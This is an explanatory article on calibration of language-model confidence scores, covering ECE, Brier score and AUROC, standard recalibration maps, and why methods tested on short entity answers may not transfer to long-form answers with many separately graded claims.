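# Why confidence recalibration that works on short entity answers may not work on long-form answers

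## What is calibrated: one short answer or a whole text

A language model can attach a confidence score to its answer, a number from 0 to 1 intended as the probability that the answer is correct. For instance, a model asked which river runs through Baghdad may reply "the Tigris" with a score of 0.9. A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking the score requires many answers. If a model gives 0.9 to a hundred answers and about ninety are right, its scores are calibrated at that level. If only sixty are right, the model is overconfident.

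Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the share of answers that are correct at each score. It matters to anyone who uses the scores to decide when to trust an answer and when to pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated. The usual remedy is recalibration, which fits a function on graded answers to turn raw scores into calibrated ones without changing the model. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are the best-known methods. Most calibration work on language models tests these methods on questions whose answer is one name, date or place. A page of text poses a problem even before a function is fitted, because the standard measures of calibration require each answer to be marked "correct" or "incorrect", and a page may not fit either label.

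### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } [0,1].$$

No finite set of answers is enough to compute this probability, since confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers may share exactly the same score. The practical substitute is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence score, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

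$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers ten entity questions. Five answers have a score of 0.9, and three of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two of those are right. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.3 in the upper bin and 0.2 in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.25.

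ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also defines a variant in which every bin holds the same number of answers. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel each other out, so a small difference in ECE between two papers may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

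The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence score $c_i$ and the grade $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the ten-answer example, a right answer at 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared errors add up to 3.05, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.305 (lower is better).

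The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives twice today's figure. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. He noted that a forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on today's. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. He also warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies well without being useful, and said that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1.

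That warning concerns discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half.

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

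Here $c^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the incorrect one. Five of the ten answers above are correct and five are incorrect, which makes 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in nine pairs, the incorrect answer has the higher score in four, and the scores tie in twelve. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

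Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists using one reader's five-point ratings of 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal. The reader's AUROC was 0.893. About a tenth of the pairs were ties. Language models can produce many more, because the scores they state in words tend to repeat a few values. As *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) explains, the half point for each tie gives the average of the highest and lowest AUROC that ordering the tied cases could produce.

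### A calibrated score can be useless

Confidence scores can be calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose each of the same ten answers gets a score of 0.5, which is the base rate, the share of all answers in the dataset that are correct. All ten answers then fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so ECE is zero. But every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, and the scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

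| Scores on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for five | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.240 | 0.60 |

The constant score also beats the raw scores on the Brier score, even though that measure is supposed to reward good ranking. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the raw scores in the table, uncertainty from the base rate contributes 0.25, miscalibration adds 0.065, and resolution (how far accuracy in each group departs from the base rate) subtracts only 0.01. A method can therefore improve its Brier score considerably just by moving its scores toward the base rate. The last row shows the hoped-for result of recalibration, in which the scores keep their original order and match the accuracies.

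Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1. But if half its answers are right, its ECE with ten bins is 0.47.

Some papers use other names for these two properties. *CALIBER* (2026), for example, calls them "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction". An ECE figure without an AUROC figure is weak evidence that a confidence score is useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the constant score as their reason for measuring both, and one of their experiments shows a mild version of the problem in a trained model. They used calibration training, which changes the model itself, on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The reward was for correct answers, minus a penalty for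 the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated scores among a few values it used often until the average was about right, without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A constant score also stays calibrated only while the model's accuracy stays the same. In tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 48.2% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 20.5% in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A constant score of 0.482 would have an ECE of zero on SimpleQA and 0.277 on Humanity's Last Exam.

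### Three things that papers call "open-ended" or "long-form"

All of these measures take the grade $y_i$ as given. That is reasonable for a short answer like "the Tigris", because a grader compares it with the reference answer stored with the dataset and records 1 or 0. The terms "open-ended" and "long-form" cover at least three kinds of output for which grading works differently, or seems as if it should.

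For calibration, a long chain of reasoning that ends in a short answer still counts as a short answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe such a response as a reasoning trace, followed by an answer and then a confidence score. An automatic checker compares the answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0. The trace may run to several pages, but it is not graded, and the confidence score refers only to the answer.

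However, the trace can matter a lot to the quality of the score. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, each with a margin of roughly ±0.09. The early score was therefore no better than chance at predicting which problems the model would get right. On factual recall questions, the gain from waiting was modest.

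A sentence answer is a free-text answer of one or a few sentences that makes one main point. For example, a model asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds may write that the seeds pass through the digestive system, or that they come out undigested. The grade is still yes or no, but many wordings are correct and the reference answer contains only one or a few of them. A judge, usually another language model, therefore has to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference. In their definitions, Wang, Xiao and colleagues group the model's sampled answers by meaning and give each group a single grade of 1 or 0.

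Their paper also shows how loose the vocabulary is. Its title uses the term "open-ended" question answering, but the paper describes SimpleQA as "short-form factoid" and PopQA, another of its datasets, as "long-tail entity-centric". "Open-ended" here means that the model writes its own answer instead of picking from a list of options, and that answer is very often a name. A reader who takes a result labeled "open-ended" as evidence about paragraphs will be misled.

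A long-form answer makes many claims, some of which may be right and others wrong, where a claim is one statement that can be checked by itself. A biography is the standard case. The model may get the birthplace and the profession right and invent a prize. Neither 1 nor 0 describes the result well. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) splits the text into $N$ claims, grades each claim $y_i$ as true or false, and uses the share of true claims as the grade of the whole:

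$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The share of true claims in a text does not reflect how much the text leaves out. A biography with 27 true claims out of 30 scores 0.9, the same as one with nine out of ten, and a biography of only three safe, true statements scores 1.

This form differs from the other two in the number of claims it makes, which length doesn't reliably indicate. A proof that runs for pages and ends in an integer gets a yes-or-no grade, while a bare list of a dozen film titles can be half right.

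### Correctness as a matter of degree

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of the problem for long text in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. They observed that a single confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. A score of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 70% of the answer is correct.

The two readings can give very different numbers. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and assume for simplicity that the errors are independent. The expected share of true claims is 0.95, but the chance that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. A model that gives this answer a confidence of 0.95 is well calibrated if confidence means the expected share of true claims, but overconfident by 0.59 if it means the chance that every claim is true. A short answer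 such as "the Tigris" makes only one claim, so both readings give the same number.

Huang and colleagues replace the single confidence score with a distribution over levels of correctness, so a model can put, say, 60% on "mostly correct" and 30% on "about half correct". The grade is also a distribution. For most of their datasets, GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, and for question answering it does so three times to capture disagreement between the markings. Under the rubric for one dataset, an answer gets a 5 only if every fact is accurate and the question is fully resolved, while an answer with about half its facts right gets a 2, which is rescaled to 0.4. The rubric also penalises omissions and irrelevance, so the grade measures overall quality, and a 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the claims are true.

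To check whether GPT-4's grades are reliable enough to calibrate against, three people scored 75 answers from each of two datasets. GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human mark on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for a paragraph covering each interpretation. The correlation was 0.72 on ELI5, which collects requests for simple explanations from a Reddit forum. The automatic measures used in earlier work matched the human marks less closely, with correlations of 0.48 on ASQA and 0.43 on ELI5. However, the human markers agreed with each other less on ELI5 than on ASQA, so when the answer is an explanation, part of the apparent error in a confidence score may be disagreement about what a good explanation is.

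When correctness has more than two levels, the measures of calibration have to change too. Huang and colleagues compute a separate calibration error for each level, treating "the answer is exactly at this level" as the event to predict, and average the errors weighted by how common each level is. Because the usual AUROC requires answers to be split into two groups, they instead use the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness, along with a measure of how well the confidence scores pick out answers above a chosen quality.

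On long answers, as on names, a low calibration error can come from giving nearly every answer the same score, so it isn't enough to show that confidence tracks quality. One of their baselines uses the likelihood that the model assigns to its own sentences, and on long answers it puts nearly all its confidence on the lowest level of correctness. Averaged over five models, its calibration error on ASQA was 28.2%, better than the 32.8% from repeatedly asking the model whether its answer was true. But its correlation with actual quality was only 0.7%, compared with 14.2% for the repeated questions.

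### The datasets

According to *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, most work on language model calibration uses short-form datasets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where answers typically have fewer than ten words. Seven datasets recur in the evidence on how well recalibration transfers.

| Dataset | Where the questions come from | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts wrote them for quizzes. | Short entity answer, usually with a list of accepted aliases |
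| Natural Questions (NQ-Open) | People typed them into Google. The NQ-Open version keeps the questions with short answers and leaves out the Wikipedia page. | Short entity answer |
| PopQA | A program filled templates with facts from the database Wikidata, many of them about obscure people and works. | Short entity answer |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI collected hard factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. | Short entity answer |
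| HotpotQA | Crowd workers wrote questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. | Short entity answer, sometimes yes or no, often after several steps of reasoning |
| MS MARCO | People typed them into Bing, and human writers composed answers from web passages. | Many sentence answers, along with short phrases and numbers |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers wrote 817 questions that tempt people into a common false belief. | Mostly sentence answers |

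The first five datasets have short entity answers, which are graded right or wrong even if the model reasons for a page first. HotpotQA is harder than TriviaQA because its questions take more steps to answer, but the answers are just as short. Wording starts to matter in MS MARCO and TruthfulQA. Most TruthfulQA answers are about a sentence long, with one main point and several acceptable wordings, though the dataset is sometimes treated as a test of long-form generation because its answers are free text. None of the seven datasets requires a text with many separately graded claims, so a method that improves calibration on all of them could still fail on a biography.

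## How recalibration works and what it cannot change

Recalibration starts from a set of graded answers. Someone runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, records a confidence score for each answer, and grades each answer 1 or 0. They use part of this set to fit a function $g$, the recalibration map, which takes a raw score $c$ and returns a new score $g(c)$. They then test $g$ on the remaining answers by comparing the new scores with the grades.

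The test answers have to be separate because a flexible map can fit chance patterns in the answers used to build it. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which fits such a map to its evaluation data only as a diagnostic, warns that the fit can look too good on a small sample. The procedure also assumes that the grades are correct and that, as Guo and colleagues state, the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that the map will work on a different dataset.

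### Four maps

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the log-odds of the score:

$$z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts log-odds back into a score. Histogram binning and isotonic regression recalibrate scores without log-odds, using the accuracy of answers with similar scores.

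| Method | New score | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$, with $T > 0$ | 1 |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az + b)$ | 2 |
| Histogram binning | $\theta_m$, the accuracy of the fitting answers in bin $m$ | One per bin, often 10 to 20 |
| Isotonic regression | The non-decreasing step function that minimizes $\sum_i (g(c_i) - y_i)^2$ | One per step, plus the edges of the steps; the data determine how many |

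The usual way to choose $T$, or $a$ and $b$, is to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the grades, which becomes very large when a wrong answer has a score near 1:

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln g(c_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-g(c_i))\,\bigr]$$

A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score away from it. Temperature scaling rarely overfits because it fits only one number. Guo and colleagues found it was often the most effective method for image and document classifiers, where it rescales a whole list of class scores at once. But when there is only a single confidence score, no temperature can move it from one side of 0.5 to the other, so a model that gives 0.9 to answers that are right 20% of the time will still be badly overconfident afterwards.

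Platt scaling removes that limitation, since $b$ shifts all the log-odds up or down. The fit can still be unreliable when the fitting set contains very few errors, because the slope $a$ then depends on a handful of answers. Platt scaling also can't fit a relationship between score and accuracy that is far from a sigmoid curve.

Histogram binning can follow almost any shape if there are enough answers in each bin. The fitted value of a bin is an average of ones and zeros, so its standard error is $\sqrt{\theta_m(1-\theta_m)/n_m}$, where $n_m$ is the number of fitting answers in the bin. If 60% of the answers in a bin are right, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.15 with ten. With many narrow bins and few answers, the fitted map is therefore mostly noise.

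Isotonic regression is even more flexible, because the edges of its steps also depend on the data. One way to compute it is to sort the answers by score and merge neighboring groups whenever the group with the higher score has the lower accuracy. For example, suppose four equally large groups have accuracies of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, in order of score. The middle two are out of order, so they merge into one step at 0.45. In small samples, the map is least reliable at its ends. If all scores are distinct and the highest-scoring answer is right, the top step is exactly 1, even if it covers only that answer.

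### A worked example

Suppose half of 1,000 entity answers have a score of 0.9 and are right 60% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.8 and are right 20% of the time. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.6, so ECE is 0.45. The Brier score is 0.33 for the first half and 0.52 for the second, or 0.425 overall.

Mapping 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.2 reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. Isotonic regression finds this map, and so does histogram binning if the two scores fall in separate bins. Platt scaling finds it with $a \approx 2.21$ and $b \approx -4.45$. Temperature scaling can't, because it can't move a score across 0.5, and 0.8 has to become 0.2. The likelihood keeps improving as $T$ grows, so the fit pushes both scores toward 0.5, where the Brier score is about 0.25.

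AUROC is 0.71 both before and after the successful map. Pairing each of the 400 right answers with each of the 600 wrong ones gives 240,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 120,000 pairs, and the two scores tie in 100,000. Counting ties as half gives 170,000 out of 240,000, or 0.71.

Recalibration does help a user who applies a fixed threshold. With raw scores, a rule such as "accept anything above 0.5" accepts all 1,000 answers, while after recalibration it accepts only the better half. But the user could have got the same 500 answers by setting the threshold at 0.85 on the raw scores. And no function of the score can separate the 200 wrong answers in the upper half from the 300 right ones, because all 500 have the same score.

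### Why the ranking stays the same

Suppose $g$ is strictly increasing, meaning a higher raw score always becomes a higher new score. Take any correct answer, with score $c^{+}$, and any incorrect answer, with score $c^{-}$.

- If $c^{+} > c^{-}$, then $g(c^{+}) > g(c^{-})$, and the pair still counts 1 toward AUROC.
- If $c^{+} = c^{-}$, then $g(c^{+}) = g(c^{-})$, and the pair still counts one half.
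- If $c^{+} < c^{-}$, then $g(c^{+}) < g(c^{-})$, and the pair still counts 0.

AUROC is the average of these counts over all pairs, so it can't change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the Brier score can rise or fall under the same map.

Temperature scaling of a single score is strictly increasing, as is Platt scaling with a positive slope, so both preserve the ranking of scores. Isotonic regression is only non-decreasing, so it can map different scores to the same value and create ties. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) describes calibration as fixable and discrimination as the hard part, and claims that AUROC is unchanged under every non-decreasing map. This claim is slightly too strong, because new ties can change AUROC. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) states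 more carefully that the ranking is preserved except for how ties are handled.

The exceptions matter most when the raw ranking is backwards. If the accuracies in the example are swapped, so that answers at 0.9 are right 20% of the time and those at 0.8 are right 60% of the time, raw AUROC is 0.29. Isotonic regression merges the two groups at 0.4, which raises AUROC to 0.50. Histogram binning and Platt scaling with a negative slope both put the groups in the correct order, which raises it to 0.71. These gains are possible only where higher scores go with lower accuracy.

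The Brier score shows the same limit from another side. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with score $p_k$, $q_k$ their accuracy and $\bar{y}$ the base rate. The mean squared error of the answers at one score is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between score and accuracy. The second is the error that remains even if the score equals the accuracy. Averaging over all scores and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

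$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Here reliability is $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, resolution is $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, and uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. Only reliability contains the scores $p_k$. Resolution depends on which answers share a score and how accurate each group is. A strictly increasing map changes the groups' scores without moving any answer between groups, so it doesn't change resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate $\bar{y}$.

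| Scores in the worked example | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.425 | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated: 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Base rate for every answer: 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Giving every answer the base rate as its score would achieve all but 0.04 of the improvement from 0.425 to 0.200. The remaining 0.04 comes from the ranking. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that no recalibration map can do better than replacing each score with the accuracy of the answers that have that score. Lowering the error further requires a different score that retains more information about which answers are right.

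This split is exact when the scores take a limited set of values, as stated confidences usually do. Continuous scores need to be binned first, because if every answer has its own score, each group has an accuracy of 0 or 1 and the split is uninformative. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the split then describes the binned scores and not the originals.

### Separate maps for groups of questions

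One way to add information is to let the map depend on the question as well as the score. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this for language models in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*. They start from the fact that scores can be calibrated on average but wrong for everyone who uses them. In their example, four question-and-answer pairs all have a confidence of 0.8. Two belong to a group with an average accuracy of 0.65 and two to a group with an average of 0.95. The overall accuracy is 0.8, so the scores are calibrated on average, but they are too high for a user who asks only about the first group and too low for one who asks only about the second.

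QA-calibration therefore requires the scores to match the accuracy within each group:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = s) = p$$

Manggala and colleagues form the groups by using DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each question and its answer into a list of 768 numbers. They then repeatedly split the space of these lists, along one dimension at a time, so that similar question-answer pairs end up in the same group. Each group has its own histogram-binning map, fitted on about 50 answers per bin, which is used to recalibrate the confidence of new answers in that group.

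Unlike a single increasing map, this method can improve discrimination. In the four-pair example, all the raw scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.50. Giving 0.65 to one group and 0.95 to the other raises it to about 0.73. The extra information comes from the grouping, so the gain depends on how well the groups separate easy questions from hard ones.

It also needs many more graded answers. With 32 groups, four bins per group and 50 answers per bin, the fitting set needs 6,400. Manggala and colleagues acknowledge that small groups lead to overfitting. Their second method fits a scaling function before averaging within bins. *MBCT* (2022) describes an earlier method with the same order of steps, which uses scaling to reduce variance. On five question-answering datasets, Manggala and colleagues report gains of roughly 10–40% in calibration within groups and up to 30% in selective answering, where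 the system answers only if its confidence is high enough. The gain in selective answering is more informative because selective answering depends on how confidence ranks the answers.

### Stated confidence on PopQA and Natural Questions

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) test ordinary recalibration on short entity answers. They mainly study which parts of a model's network inflate its stated confidence, and they compare their own remedy with the four standard maps. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered a question and then, in a second step, stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 99. They fitted each map on half of the graded scores and measured ECE with ten bins on the other half.

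| Model and dataset | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

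Platt scaling almost eliminates the calibration error on all three sets of entity answers, while temperature scaling removes only about half of it. Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, which would explain the difference. If it pushes nearly all scores to 0.5, the remaining ECE is the distance from 0.5 to the base rate. An ECE of 0.302 on PopQA would then put the base rate near 0.20. On MMLU, where the raw scores are much less inflated, temperature scaling's single parameter is enough.

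Platt scaling may have reached an ECE of 0.008 by giving almost every answer a score close to the base rate, which is near 0.20. Zhao and colleagues report neither Brier scores nor AUROC for the four maps, so this can't be checked directly. But they do report Brier scores for their own remedy, which changes the activity of ten components inside the network while the model states its confidence. Replacing that activity with an average value lowered ECE on PopQA to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. If the base rate is 0.20, a constant score of 0.20 would have a Brier score of 0.16. A gentler version of the remedy had a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. So in this case the version with the lower ECE had less resolution, and its scores were about as informative as a constant.

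The same is probably true of Platt scaling, though this is less certain. Zhao and colleagues describe the raw scores as poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Platt scaling with a positive slope can't improve that separation. One of their control experiments suggests why the scores are poor. When Qwen2.5-3B was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer with the true one, and the internal signal for high confidence fell by 8.5 points. Replacing it with a different plausible but wrong answer lowered the signal by 7.7 points. The signal seems to depend much more on whether the answer is the model's own than on whether it is true.

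A recalibration map that moves nearly every confidence score to 0.20 is still an improvement over raw scores that are more than 0.5 too high. A user can learn from the new scores that the model is right about one time in five on questions like these, but can learn little about which answers are right.

The last two columns of the table are odd because histogram binning did far worse than Platt scaling on PopQA and made the scores on MMLU worse. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since half of PopQA is about 7,100 answers and half of MMLU about 7,000, which should be plenty for ten or twenty bins. A difference between the two halves might contribute, but it should have hurt Platt scaling as well. Zhao and colleagues offer no explanation, and the results come from a single split, so the ranking of the four methods is less trustworthy than the size of the gap between raw and Platt-scaled scores.

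### Numerical answers to mathematical problems

A second study of short, checkable answers gives clearer evidence about the constant score because it includes Brier scores. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. They chose mathematics because the final number can be compared with a known answer, whereas correctness in open-ended dialogue is ambiguous. They graded only the number after a fixed marker.

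One of Ma and colleagues' confidence scores is the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its final answer. These scores are nearly always close to 1. On GSMHard, Llama-3.1-8B is right 35% of the time, and the raw ECE is 0.622. They applied temperature scaling to the probabilities of all possible tokens, so the barrier at 0.5 doesn't apply. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on the test set, or accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

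| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, raw → scaled | Brier score, raw → scaled | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 → 0.080 | 0.167 → 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 → 0.091 | 0.606 → 0.219 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 → 0.044 | 0.062 → 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 → 0.131 | 0.298 → 0.210 | 0.210 |

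A constant would have achieved almost all of the drop from 0.606 to 0.219. The scaled Llama scores beat the constant by about 0.01, and the scaled Qwen scores don't beat it. Some of this weak performance comes from leftover miscalibration, especially for Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, where ECE is still 0.131. Even so, by this measure a user of Qwen3-4B would lose nothing by ignoring the scores and using the model's accuracy instead.

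The same effect is easier to see in the fitted parameters. Ma and colleagues compute another score by asking the model whether its answer is true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". Platt scaling of this score for DeepSeek-R1-8B on SVAMP gave $a = 0.022$ and $b = 0.83$. Because the slope $a$ is so close to zero, every raw score from 0.5 to 0.9999 becomes a number between 0.70 and 0.74. The model's accuracy is 72.8%, so giving practically every answer this base rate reduced ECE from 0.241 to 0.013, one of the lowest errors in the study.

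For Qwen3-4B on the same dataset, the fitted slope was −0.30. A negative slope reverses the ranking, so answers with higher original confidence received lower recalibrated scores. ECE still improved from 0.058 to 0.032, so the reversal can't be detected from ECE alone. The model gets 94.3% of these problems right, so the slope depends on a small number of errors.

How much data a map needs also depends on how common errors are. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded answers were often enough for a large improvement, and that GSMHard needed fewer than the two easier datasets. At Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on each dataset, 50 random answers contain about 32 errors on GSMHard but about nine on GSM8K, and overconfidence is hard to estimate from nine errors. Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the fitting set, although a map fitted on such a sample would need a correction for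 the changed base rate.

Recalibration can also worsen scores that are already well calibrated. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of the true-or-false score from 0.055 to 0.076. The fitting set had 7,473 problems, so overfitting is again an unlikely cause. Five of the six scores that Ma and colleagues tested on this model and dataset had an ECE between 0.074 and 0.076 after isotonic regression, whatever their ECE had been before. This similarity suggests that the model's accuracy differed by about seven points between the fitting and test problems, even though both sets came from GSM8K.

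## Where confidence scores come from and why entity answers suit them

Since recalibration can't add information to a confidence score, its success depends on what the raw score measures. Researchers take scores from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, outside facts about the answer, or agreement among repeated answers to the same question. Each works best when the answer is a single name, date or number, though for different reasons.

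### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P(t_i \mid \text{question},\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This is the probability of one exact string, but correctness depends on meaning. As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out, a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one string therefore has two factors:

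$$P(\text{string} \mid \text{question}) = P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning, question})$$

For a name, the second factor is usually close to 1 because there are few ways to write it, so the string's probability mostly reflects how confident the model is in that answer. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to Paris being the capital of France. If it almost always writes the bare word, the string "Paris" has a probability of nearly 0.9. If the prompt asks for a sentence, and the model uses its most likely wording a quarter of the time when it answers Paris, that sentence has a probability of only 0.225, although the model is no less certain about the capital.

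A recalibration map could correct for this if the wording factor were the same for every question, but it varies. An answer whose meaning has probability 0.9 and whose wording, given that meaning, has probability 0.2 scores 0.18, while an answer with 0.5 for both scores 0.25. The answer with the less likely meaning ranks higher, and no increasing map can reverse that order.

Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them keeps longer answers from scoring near zero, but it dilutes the effect of the tokens that matter. In a 12-token sentence where the name has a probability of 0.3 and the other 11 tokens average 0.95, the mean is 0.90.

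On short answers, the probability of the whole string can rank answers very well. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) compared several scores for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, and string probability had the highest AUROC, 0.800. Its ECE was 0.263, so it still needed recalibration. They caution that this score depends on answers having a standard form, which rules out long text.

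In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examine such products over longer text. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 models to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of word problems, to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But they graded only a final number or a yes-or-no judgment on one multiple-choice option, so what the paper calls "long-form" answers are short answers that follow long reasoning.

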